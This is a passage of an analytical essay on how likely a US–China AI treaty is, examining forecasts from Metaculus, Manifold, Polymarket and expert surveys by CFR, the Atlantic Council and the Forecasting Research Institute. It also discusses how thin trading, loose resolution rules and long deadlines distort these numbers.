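If 62% is the right rate, the 58% chance of signature by 2035 that forecasters gave in December 2024 implies a 36% chance of being party to the treaty. The crowd's most recent figure for that was 30%. The difference in wording would then account for about 22 of the 28 points between the two forecasts, and noise could easily account for the other six. The signature question on Metaculus had only 19 forecasters in January 2025. Seven more had joined by the autumn, when the figure for 2035 was 19 points lower.

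The rate implied by these ratios should rise with later deadlines, because governments have longer to ratify a treaty by 2040 than by 2030. In late 2024 it fell slightly, most likely because people answered each question without checking it against the other.

The same 62% suggests that the June 2026 forecast for being party to a treaty might have been roughly 7% for 2030, 22% for 2035 and 28% for 2040. Nobody made these forecasts. The 7% is probably too high, because a treaty signed in 2029 would leave almost no time for a Senate vote.

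### What larger crowds expect

Other Metaculus questions attract more people, and they cover several rungs of the ladder. These are the June 2026 figures.

| Outcome | Deadline | Probability | Forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members | Before 2029 | 49% | 90 |
| An international agency overseeing transformative AI | Before 2030 | 42% | 86 |
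| The US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 12% | 31 |
| The US and China agree to limit frontier AI development | Before 2029 | 9% | 144 |
| The US and China sign a treaty limiting AGI | Before 2030 | 5% | 110 |

The probability drops sharply once the outcome requires both powers to take part and some restriction on development. Metaculus forecasts of 9% for an agreement limiting frontier AI and 5% for a treaty limiting AGI are the best crowd evidence on a strong regime, since they have the largest samples and the closest wording. Neither question's short title mentions verification or enforcement, so a strong regime is probably even less likely. The agreement can reasonably have the higher figure despite being due a year earlier, because two governments can reach an agreement without signing a treaty, and they can limit frontier AI in milder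 ways than a limit on AGI would require.

The 42% for an international agency is harder to reconcile with the rest. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) opened on 8 October 2023, less than a month before the Bletchley summit. It concerns an agency for transformative AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Transformative AI means systems that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In December 2024 the crowd of 69 forecasters put the probability at 50%, and the middle half of the forecasts ranged from 20% to 65%.

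The IAEA is based on a treaty that both superpowers joined at the start. If forecasters had that in mind, they could not coherently give the AI agency a 42% chance and a US–China treaty that only monitors development a 12% chance. They may be imagining an agency that leaves out one of the two countries, or one that only advises. Either would be much weaker than the comparison with the IAEA suggests.

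The proposed safety organisation is weaker still, because three G7 countries could found it without the United States, and China is not in the G7. Its forecast has also fluctuated. It was 46% in September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), a one-week side question on which 84 participants, possibly including bots, predicted how the forecast itself would move. By October it was 40%. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* showed 35% at some later point, with 86 forecasters, and 49% in June 2026, with 90.

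Users' arguments attached to that forecast cited possible AI disasters as a reason for a higher chance and opposition from David Sacks as a reason for a lower one. They listed American opposition as a reason for both, which makes some sense because it might push Europe, Canada and Japan to set up an arrangement of their own.

### Comparisons that make the treaty figures look high

Forecasts of related events provide a check on the small treaty questions. In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance in October 2025 that the United States would join a ban on autonomous weapons before 2031. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. Yet at about the same time, 26 forecasters gave a 26% chance that the United States and China would both sign a treaty on AI development before 2030,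 although nobody had begun negotiating on that subject.

The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because a treaty that only monitors development would require less of a government than a ban on a weapon. But a fivefold difference is still large, and the treaty forecast's later fall to 12% brought it closer to what you would expect from the weapons forecast.

In June 2026, 106 people forecasting a question on a list from Metaculus gave a 40% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity at all before 2050. The forecast on the signature question was 45% for 2040. A treaty that really controlled training would normally require American restrictions on computing, so it should be less likely than those restrictions, especially with ten years less to happen. Either the small crowd on the signature question was too optimistic, or much of its 45% reflects the chance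 of treaties that would only collect information.

Short titles can also mislead in the other direction. The June list on Metaculus showed an 11% chance that AI labs would collaborate "at least a little" on safety in 2030. Companies already do that by any ordinary standard, so the full criteria must be much stricter than the title suggests.

### A small crowd and a moving deadline

Treaties interest Metaculus users far less than AI progress does. In October 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast the arrival of the first general AI system on Metaculus, roughly sixty times as many as had forecast the signing of a treaty in June. A few dozen forecasters can be enough if they are chosen for their track record, as the Pro Forecasters were for Metaculus's AI policy workshop with the Future of Life Institute, but the forecasters on the treaty questions were self-selected.

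In June 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033. By October, it had moved to November 2030. Of the 36% chance of a signed treaty before 2035, 24 percentage points fell in the years from 2030 to 2034. If the October date is about right, a treaty signed before 2035 would most likely come around or after the arrival of general AI, too late to keep it from being built.

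All the treaty figures predate the diplomacy of autumn 2026. In June, 97 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the head of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet would pledge limits on AI autonomy before 2027. Three months later, Altman publicly agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development. His statement may not meet the question's criteria, but it suggests that forecasters in June did not anticipate the change of mood. They also could not account for September's US–China incident channel, which CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) called a safety channel. The channel would not resolve any of the treaty questions, but it might change the forecasts.

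### Play-money markets on Manifold

Manifold's users have created markets on several of the same outcomes. The symbol Ṁ stands for mana, the site's play money. New users start with Ṁ1,000.

| Outcome | Deadline | Date of reading | Price | Traders | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforced international moratorium | End of 2033 | March 2026 | 23% | 9 | Ṁ3,300 |
| US–China agreement restricting frontier research | End of 2026 | 10 March 2026 | 6% | 10, over five outcomes | Ṁ2,400, over five outcomes |
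| Binding AI treaty among three or more states | End of 2026 | June 2026 | Not among the top twenty | 248, over all outcomes | Ṁ62,000, over all outcomes |
| US–China dialogue commits to a shared safety benchmark | End of 2027 | May 2026 | 25% | 0 | None |

The moratorium market on Manifold has the strictest rules. Besides the conditions on countries and enforcement, they exclude bans on narrow uses such as autonomous weapons and require the market to resolve to no if the intention to enforce is unclear. Given those rules, 23% is high, more than four times the 5% that Metaculus users gave to the mere signing of an AGI treaty. The market's four extra years explain only part of the difference. But only nine people had traded, and the total volume was little more than the starting balances of three new users.

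The market on restricting frontier research before 2027 is part of Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a set of predictions that an AI system manages. A user proposed an option on an international slowdown, and the system worded it as an agreement to restrict research "to mitigate extinction risks". Another user then asked for a list of qualifying countries. The system changed the title to require at least the United States and China, but under its explanation, any two of eight powers still qualified, including France and Germany. An agreement between only those two would meet the explanation's terms but not the title's, and traders would have to guess which applied.

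Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lists a treaty as one of many possible outcomes. The market's creator, a user called mr_mino, told a trader that at least three countries had to sign and that the text had to be legally binding, like the Montreal Protocol. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations would not count. Manifold ranks the outcomes by price. In April 2026 the treaty ranked below the twentieth outcome, which was at 67%, so its price could have been anywhere below that.

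The rules do not require the treaty to limit frontier AI or to include the United States and China. The Council of Europe convention, which states began signing in 2024, would meet every requirement except the date. A yes resolution would therefore not show that a strong regime existed. The same market includes a pause of at least a month by frontier companies, for which mr_mino is stricter. The companies must agree not to advance their models' capabilities, and a month without releases is not enough.

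The 25% for a shared US–China benchmark is the least informative number because nobody had traded in that market. Manifold can display a price without any traders because a formula takes the other side of each bet, and the price stays at its opening value until somebody bets. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions created this market, *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark*. The system's own estimate, included in the market's description, is 7%, less than a third of the displayed price.

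Its rules are unusually careful, though, and they show how far the 2026 talks were from a technical commitment. Both governments must publish the same or nearly the same text within 24 hours, with the endorsement of a cabinet-level official or a direct deputy. The text must name a specific set of tests or define a joint standard. An agreement to recognise each other's separate standards would not qualify, and neither would the oral guardrails from Shenzhen.

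### A real-money price on a company pause

In October 2026, Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, had a contract on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. On 10 October the price implied a 40% chance, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. called this far too high for investors in AI infrastructure to ignore, because traders had real money at risk.

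The price implied a 40% chance of a full halt within three weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement four weeks earlier that "pacing" did not mean halting training. Traders may have expected the contract to count a short or partial pause, or may have thought that Anthropic had undisclosed trouble. The article doesn't report the contract's rules or how much money was behind the price, so it gives little basis for choosing between these explanations.

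The contract is evidence that traders took voluntary restraint seriously in the month after Amodei's essay, but a treaty between states would require much more than a pause by one company. Such a pause could even make coordination seem less urgent in Washington if rivals carried on.

### How thin trading distorts a price

In a busy market, anyone who pushes the price away from the evidence loses money to the traders who notice, but in a market with ten traders, there may be nobody to notice. On Manifold, the probability of an agreement to restrict frontier research fell by a third, from 9% on 7 March 2026 to 6% three days later. The number of traders on the whole set of predictions rose from six to ten over the same period. About Ṁ500 was traded across all five outcomes in those three days, which is less mana than a new user gets for free.

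Real-money sites have a related problem, visible in the gap between buying and selling prices. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* is a useful example because it had attracted about $319,000 in trades by November 2026 and its deadline was more than a year away, at the end of 2027. The site displayed a 7% chance of a valuation between $2 trillion and $2.25 trillion. A yes share in that outcome cost 11.1 cents and a no share cost 96.8 cents, so buying both cost 107.9 cents for a certain payout of 100.

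The displayed 7% was roughly the midpoint. Traders could expect to profit from buying yes only if they thought the chance was above 11.1%, and from buying no only if they thought it was below 3.2%. Traders with estimates in between had no reason to trade. The market therefore could not distinguish 4% from 11% for an event about as unlikely as an AI treaty, even with tens of thousands of dollars behind that one outcome.

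### Money locked up until 2033

Long deadlines also make traders wait for their money. In March 2026, a dollar contract with the same price and deadline as Manifold's moratorium market would have cost 23 cents for yes and 77 cents for no, with each winning share paying $1 at the end of 2033. A trader who believed the true chance was 10% would expect a no share to pay 90 cents on average. That is a gain of 17% over almost eight years, or only 2% a year.

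If she can earn 4% a year safely elsewhere, she should refuse the bet even though she is sure the price is wrong. At that rate, $1 paid at the end of 2033 is worth about 74 cents in March 2026, so she should pay at most 0.90 × 74 ≈ 66 cents for a no share. A no share falls to that price only when the yes price reaches 34 cents. She should buy a yes share only below 0.10 × 74 ≈ 7 cents.

So she doesn't trade at any price between 7 and 34 cents. That range extends 3 points below her estimate and 24 points above it, which is why long-dated prices for unlikely events tend to be too high. Manifold's traders give up no interest, but they could use the same mana on questions that resolve next month and gain rankings and bragging rights on the site sooner.

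Some people would bet against an AI treaty because they expect an unregulated race that ends badly. They would collect their winnings in the world where money might do them the least good. This gives them a reason to pay less for "no" shares, which would push the price of "yes" up further. Nobody knows how large this effect is, or whether it exists at all.

### Loose rules and the people who apply them

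A market's price also reflects the chance that the person resolving it will make a surprising decision. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI xrisk seem to be handled seriously* warned traders that the market would resolve "in opinionated ways". One of its conditions is active progress towards an international organisation that can stop an actor from going ahead alone, and reasonable people could disagree about what counts as active progress.

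Another market, on whether AI safety advocates achieve a "significant global slowdown" by the end of 2027, uses a checklist instead. Manifold requires any two of three developments: a formal agreement among at least three of the five leading AI countries, voluntary slowdowns by at least three of the five leading laboratories, and substantial regulatory barriers in three of the five countries. Company promises and national laws would therefore satisfy the checklist without any agreement between states. Traders also have to decide whether safety concerns caused the slowdown.

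Sometimes the person applying the rules gets a fact wrong. In the 2026 collection that includes the binding treaty, one outcome depended on whether OpenAI's GPT-4o model would remain free. When a trader pointed out that it wasn't, mr_mino replied that it was still there, then realized he was seeing it through a paid subscription and resolved the outcome as no. The mistake was corrected only because a trader objected, and a market with nine traders has fewer people to catch such mistakes.

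Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, which covers the strictest treaty proposal, has a different weakness. Under its rules, a ratification counts even if the treaty never enters into force, so the market could resolve as yes without any state being legally bound.

### What defenders of prediction markets reply

Defenders of prediction markets can fairly say that most of these complaints are about bad markets. Astral Codex Ten's forecasting column, *Mantic Monday*, argued that several thousand people who had put $6 million into one question had probably converged on the most accurate probability that existing knowledge allowed. If that is right, more traders and more money would correct a bad price, but none of the AI treaty markets on Manifold has come close to that scale.

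Sponsors can try to attract traders with a subsidy, which enlarges the pool of money that people can win by correcting the price. So far this has not worked well for AI treaties. The moratorium market had a pool of Ṁ10,000, about nine times the pool behind the *AI Singularity* predictions, but only nine traders.

The cost of waiting has partial remedies too. Traders can sell before the deadline, so someone who buys "no" at 77 cents and sells at 85 cents a year later earns about 10% without waiting for 2033. Some real-money sites also pay interest on certain open positions, which would remove most of the distortion in the example above. Early selling helps less because it depends on new traders who agree with the seller, and they may never join a market with nine people.

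The most persuasive defence of prediction markets is that their creators have to write down what would count and when, whereas a politician can call a treaty "possible" without any risk of being wrong. The benchmark market's long rules would help anyone judge the US–China dialogue, even though its price is useless. Metaculus has the same advantage, and its users stake no money, so none is locked up. It has a milder problem, which is that users can enter a forecast for 2040 and neglect it for many years without consequence.

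### How accurate long-range forecasts are

Nobody yet knows whether these crowds are good at predicting AI treaties, and the outcome at the 2030 deadline will provide only limited evidence. Suppose one forecaster gave 5% and another 12%, and no treaty appears. The first had assigned a 95% chance to that result and the second 88%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.08. If a treaty does appear, the evidence favours the second by a factor of 2.4. Telling with any confidence which forecaster is better would take dozens of similar questions, and there are too few potential US–China AI treaties to provide them.

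Evidence has to come from other subjects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues reviewed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They had chosen slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders, where accuracy also declined faster as the time horizon lengthened.

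The result is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI treaties. Nuclear proliferation is the closer parallel because it also depends on what a few governments decide about a dangerous technology, and knowledge of the subject remained useful for forecasting it over long periods. But Metaculus does not select its treaty forecasters for their knowledge of arms control. AI also changes faster than nuclear proliferation. The crowd's forecast date for general AI moved by more than two years between June and October 2026, while the number of nuclear-armed states has changed only a few times in half a century.

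AI forecasters may eventually do better than people. In September 2025, Metaculus users gave a 91% chance that an AI system would beat a team of human professionals in a forecasting tournament before 2030. By June 2026 the forecast had risen to 98%, based on 185 forecasters. But tournaments mostly use questions that resolve within weeks or months, because the organisers need results. AI systems can learn from thousands of such questions, but they have as few AI treaties to learn from as human forecasters do.

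AI systems already contribute to these forecasts. One wrote the question about a shared US–China benchmark and gave it a 7% chance, and another wrote and revised the option on restricting frontier research. In the comments on the 2026 market, three agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 introduced themselves as traders and promoted a market of their own. On a question with nine or ten participants, a few agents built on the same model could make up much of the apparent crowd, and they would probably make the same mistakes.

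## Expert panels and surveys

Organisers have seldom asked expert panels about an AI treaty. Participants in a May 2023 workshop put the chance that the United States and China would sign one by 2030 at 16%, though on average only five or six people answered each question. Larger surveys since then have covered related topics, such as how well national AI rules will fit together in 2035 or when a government will block the release of a model.

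### A baseline from before Bletchley

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the results of the two-day workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute. About 20 Pro Forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy took part. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked the specialists which developments would lead to each. Mixed teams, each with at least one Pro Forecaster, then forecast the most important of those developments.

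| Outcome | Deadline | Median forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US and China sign a treaty requiring mutual transparency over large training runs | 2030 | 16% |
| The US president publicly opposes an AI race | 2025 | 8.5% |
| China's president publicly opposes an AI race | 2025 | 5% |
| Sam Altman or Demis Hassabis publicly opposes an AI race | 2025 | About 25% each |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly promise to constrain development or deployment | Before 2027 | 50% |
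| Developers must report large training runs | 2026 | 15% |
| The US restricts computing capacity | 2027 | 15% |
| Chips must run firmware that tracks their use | 2028 | 7% |

The treaty in the first row is on the transparency rung of the ladder. A treaty that verified limits on training would almost certainly include this kind of disclosure, so 16% is in effect an upper limit on the probability the workshop would have given a strong regime by 2030.

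The median of five answers is one person's forecast, and the median of six is the midpoint between two people's, which is what the 8.5% looks like. Aldred says the forecasts have low to moderate resilience, meaning that the participants might have changed them after learning or thinking a little more.

In October 2023, Biden's executive order required developers to report large training runs. Less than six months earlier, a panel had estimated a 15% chance of such a rule by a deadline more than two years away. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so a single surprise doesn't discredit the panel, but it does suggest that the participants underestimated how quickly Washington could act alone. Trump revoked the rule in January 2025, which he could do without breaking a commitment to any other country.

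The participants thought Altman and Hassabis were about three times as likely as the American president to speak out against a race. Both men endorsed pacing in September 2026, well after the deadline. The forecast that three companies would make a joint promise, put at 50%, was still open in early December 2026, with less than a month left. Metaculus had resolved "no" on a very similar question with an earlier deadline, so the safety commitments sixteen companies made in Seoul evidently did not count. The September endorsements were separate statements, and the White House accord, which several companies signed together, does not constrain development.

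### Compute limits after an accident

In the workshop's most quoted forecasts, participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict computing power by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if none did. They usually explained the difference by saying that a frightening event would win support for policies that politicians could not otherwise propose. According to Aldred, this idea came up throughout the workshop.

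A "moderate catastrophe" meant a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led at least one senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council, such as a British cabinet minister, to express concern in public. Participants gave an 80% chance that this low threshold would be met by 2030. They gave a 2% chance of a global catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity.

These forecasts appear slightly inconsistent. If the 80% reflects a constant risk from May 2023 to the start of 2030, the chance of a moderate catastrophe before 2025 was about 33%. The overall chance of US compute restrictions by 2025 would then be 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10% ≈ 17%. But the workshop gave only 15% for restrictions by 2027, which allows the government two more years to impose them. The gap is small, and different people may have answered the two questions, but it is still a reason not to treat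 differences of a few points in these forecasts as meaningful.

The threefold increase after an accident is large enough to take more seriously, though it concerns a national policy. One team described how an accident might lead to a treaty. In its story, terrorists use a language model in 2026 to gather and fabricate blackmail material on politicians in several countries, including the United States and China. The scandal leads to resignations, suicides and an assassination. The United States then proposes a ban on training runs above about 10^28 FLOP, 10,000 times the cap in the MIRI draft. China resists at first but accepts because its access to the AI chip supply chain depends on joining.

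The story assumes that China is at least five years behind and has no model as good as GPT-4. That assumption has not held up. Scher and colleagues estimate the gain from an American pause at about six months. The United States can still offer China chips in return for signing, but a country close to the frontier gives up much more by stopping than one with no prospect of catching up.

### What outsiders would be able to find out

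Metaculus had worked on US–China agreements before the workshop. In September 2022, the Institute for Security and Technology and a team of Pro Forecasters began a project to estimate whether confidence-building measures between the two countries would succeed. These measures are diplomatic steps, such as notifications and exchanges of information, that reduce the chance of unintended escalation. Their published forecasts covered the dangers the measures were meant to address but gave no probability for any of the measures.

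One result is still relevant to treaties. The Pro Forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command and control systems by 2028 and that credible public reports would confirm this by 2038. They gave 15% for China. They thought China was more likely than the United States to do it, but the forecast also required public confirmation.

One forecaster's reasoning explains the reversal. They gave a 60% chance that the United States would adopt the technology and a 35% chance that the public would find out if it did, for a 21% chance of both. For China the figures were 70% and 15%, or about 10% for both. By this estimate, China would probably put AI into its nuclear command system, and outsiders would probably not know ten years later. Treaty inspectors would see more than journalists do, but a government considering a treaty has to decide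 whether they would see enough to detect violations.

The Pro Forecasters also gave a 19% chance that an air or naval incident between American and Chinese forces would cause military casualties before 2028. Such a clash could stop negotiations on AI regardless of either government's views on the technology.

### A survey score that is not a probability

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts between 30 April and 16 June 2026. It received 362 responses, though only 237 people answered every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that most respondents expect countries to act independently.

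Respondents used a slider to forecast how coherent AI governance would be in 2035. The scale ranged from major countries each running their own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement mechanisms. In CFR's charts, where 100 is full coherence, the mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents answered below 50, and 52% below 30. CFR reversed the scale for these charts. On the original slider, where 0 was full coherence, the mean was 68 and the median 71.

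The 32 can't be read as a 32% chance of common rules, because respondents who disagree about that chance can give the same answer. One respondent might be certain that the major countries will share a few testing standards in 2035 and enforce none of them, and put the slider at 30. Another might see a 30% chance of common, enforced rules and a 70% chance of complete fragmentation, and also choose 30 because it is the average of the outcomes she expects.

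Nobody could score a forecast of 30 on this scale against the outcome, as they could a probability, because only the two ends of the scale are defined. A world at 100 might also lack a strong regime, because its common, enforced rules could cover privacy or the labelling of AI-generated images but not frontier development.

The 80% is the share of respondents who chose the lower half of the scale, so it is not a probability either. In a shorter article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal describe this result as more than 80% expecting fragmented governance. That description fits someone who answered 10 better than someone who answered 45.

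### Accidents, conflict and a US–China deal

The CFR respondents also judged how various events would change AI governance. More than 70% expected a binding international treaty to make it more coherent, which is close to true by definition. More than 70% also expected a serious AI accident to make governance more coherent, and only 9% thought an accident would have minimal effect. They were divided on protests, with 44% expecting more coherence and 35% expecting little change. Just over half (53%) expected a US–China conflict to fragment governance.

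In their shorter article, Brandt and Segal write that more than 70% of respondents consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. The published results support a weaker claim, that most respondents thought an accident would bring countries together if one happened. The results do not show how likely respondents thought an accident was or how they ranked it against other triggers.

The largest group of respondents named a bilateral agreement between the United States and China as the most likely catalyst for a binding multilateral one. This judgment is also conditional, since someone who gives a binding agreement a 1% chance can still have a view on how it would start. Brandt and Segal themselves call a US–China deal "a dim prospect" and note that it would leave out most of the world.

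Whether such a deal would be enough depends on how many actors can build frontier AI in 2035, and the experts disagreed sharply about that number. About 46% expected two or three, while 54% expected dozens of states and private groups. Only 10% chose a score near the middle. An agreement between the United States and China could cover nearly all frontier development if there are two or three actors, but if there are dozens, it would need to become global quickly or it would restrain few besides its two signatories. A treaty might itself affect the number of actors, since 43% of respondents thought one would concentrate AI capabilities. Brandt and Segal suggest that these respondents had Cold War arms control in mind, which limited the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

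CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and a network of foreign-policy institutes, and does not present the sample as representative. Of the 232 people who gave details about themselves, 84% lived in North America. Only 3%, or about seven people, lived in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is a poor guide to what China's government might sign. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35. Nearly three-quarters rated themselves as knowledgeable about international relations, compared with 39% for the technical side of AI.

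The age skew probably affected the results. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 32% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. If more respondents had been in their thirties and forties, a majority might have expected concentration, which would have made a two-country deal look more promising.

### More cooperation on technology, through weaker institutions

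The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed a less American group earlier, in November and December 2025. The 447 respondents were strategists and foresight specialists from 72 countries. About half were US citizens, and one was a citizen of China.

In an Atlantic Council survey, 20% of respondents expected technology governance to see the greatest growth in global cooperation over the next decade, slightly more than chose climate change. Two years earlier, just after the Bletchley summit, about 14% of 288 respondents had chosen technology governance (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, *Welcome to 2034*, 2024).

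The rise may not reflect more hope for AI agreements. Respondents could choose only one field, and the share choosing climate change fell from 49% to 19% over the same period, so many people who would earlier have chosen it had to pick something else. Respondents could also choose technology governance as the field of greatest growth while expecting very little growth in any field. Technology governance also covers more than AI, including many subjects on which governments could agree without addressing frontier models.

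The Atlantic Council survey's other results are gloomier. Of its respondents, 71% expected the United Nations to lose influence by 2036 and 6% expected it to gain influence, while 58% thought AI would match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task by then. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% (58 + 71 − 100) expected both human-level AI and a weaker UN by 2036. In addition, 70% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. Most CFR respondents thought that kind of confrontation would fragment AI governance.

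### Even odds that a government blocks a model

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the most systematic of these panels, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It began in 2025 with 339 experts and also includes superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first results. The institute questions the panel repeatedly over three years, so it can follow how opinions change.

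In the ninth wave of its survey, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

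Panel members who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to step in. They also noted that the European Union would gain new powers under its AI Act in August 2026. Others thought that voluntary restraint like Anthropic's would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

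Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals. This was a serious restriction, but the institute did not count it because Anthropic had already released the models. The order showed that an administration that rejected global rules would still restrict a frontier model on its own.

Governments find unilateral restrictions much easier than treaties, and the forecasts reflect this. In the same month, the Metaculus crowd gave a 12% chance of the United States and China signing a treaty on AI development before 2030. The LEAP question requires only that one of three governments act once, on one model, and China is not among the three. Such restrictions could help bring about a treaty, because a government that can block a release has something to offer in negotiations, but they could also become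 a substitute for a treaty.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In the same wave, experts estimated the likelihood of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

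| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk by 2100 | About 30% | About 67% |

The 10% already reflects whatever treaties, laws and company policies the experts expected. Some argued that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective measures before so many people could die. Lowering the 10% to account for a possible treaty would therefore count part of the treaty's benefit twice.

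An overall estimate also needs the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, with nothing in between, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The panel's early answers about the speed of AI progress cannot simply be used as these probabilities, because the institute had asked members to predict how the panel would later judge that speed. The institute first reported the answers as if they were direct forecasts, then corrected its report after readers pointed out the error, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

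The median expert on the panel also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Assuming such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would occur by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would occur by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. They most often expected it to result from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

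The 16% is far below the 2023 workshop's 80% chance of a moderate catastrophe by 2030 mostly because the definitions differ. Fifty deaths is a much higher bar than a minister's expression of concern. CFR's published results do not give a threshold for a "serious" accident, so its respondents may have had either kind of event in mind when they predicted more coherent governance.

### How far to trust the experts

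Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in forecasts by LEAP's experts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A median of 50% can therefore occur when some experts consider a restriction imminent and others hardly expect one.

The experts may also have been too cautious about the speed of AI progress. In November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a small set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The median expert was right to favour the outcome but had allowed fourteen years for it. This mistake would affect the catastrophe forecasts less because they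 specify how fast AI progresses. The forecast of a government restriction does not, and faster progress would give governments a reason to act sooner.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts predicted events related to AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, and the two groups had performed about equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This is weak evidence of how accurate either group will be on treaty questions with deadlines in the 2030s, but it makes it harder to dismiss the 2023 workshop or LEAP for including too many specialists.

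### Judgments in words

The percentages above come from panels. The experts and commentators who wrote about a US–China agreement in September 2026 mostly described its likelihood in words, which are hard to compare because "unlikely" could mean 30% or 3%.

Many of these judgments date from the two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington. The most doubtful came from James Lewis, Elly Rostoum and their colleagues at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, who told readers in *AI Safety* (21 September 2026) to "expect little agreement". The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published a week earlier, was more balanced and advised against ruling the two leaders out.

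Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, was more hopeful. Wagman (2026) argued on 15 September in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side would hold back because it was confident enough that the other was also constrained. Such a pact would depend on verification, and the 2022 forecasts about nuclear command systems give less cause for optimism about that. Large training runs at least need chips and electricity that inspectors can look for.

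Wagman's and Lewis's views are compatible, since a pact can be workable in principle but unlikely that month. Distrust was strong, and on 17 September ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts warned that the race risked driving humanity "off a cliff". This warning concerns the consequences of failure and doesn't indicate how likely failure was.

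Altman tried to flatter Trump and Xi into a deal on AI safety by telling *Fortune* that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for one. He had an interest in rules that would bind his Chinese competitors as well as his own company. Both governments were publicly dismissive. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering". *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports these reactions and adds that many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

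Eleven days after those statements, the White House announced the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, had come closest to predicting this. Writing on 22 September, he thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks. Lewis and his colleagues could also claim to have been right, because "little" is vague enough to include a small agreement such as a dialogue. The episode is a reason not to rely on public statements, since the two governments agreed to talk soon after ridiculing the idea of a slowdown.

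## Estimates reasoned from treaty history and warning events

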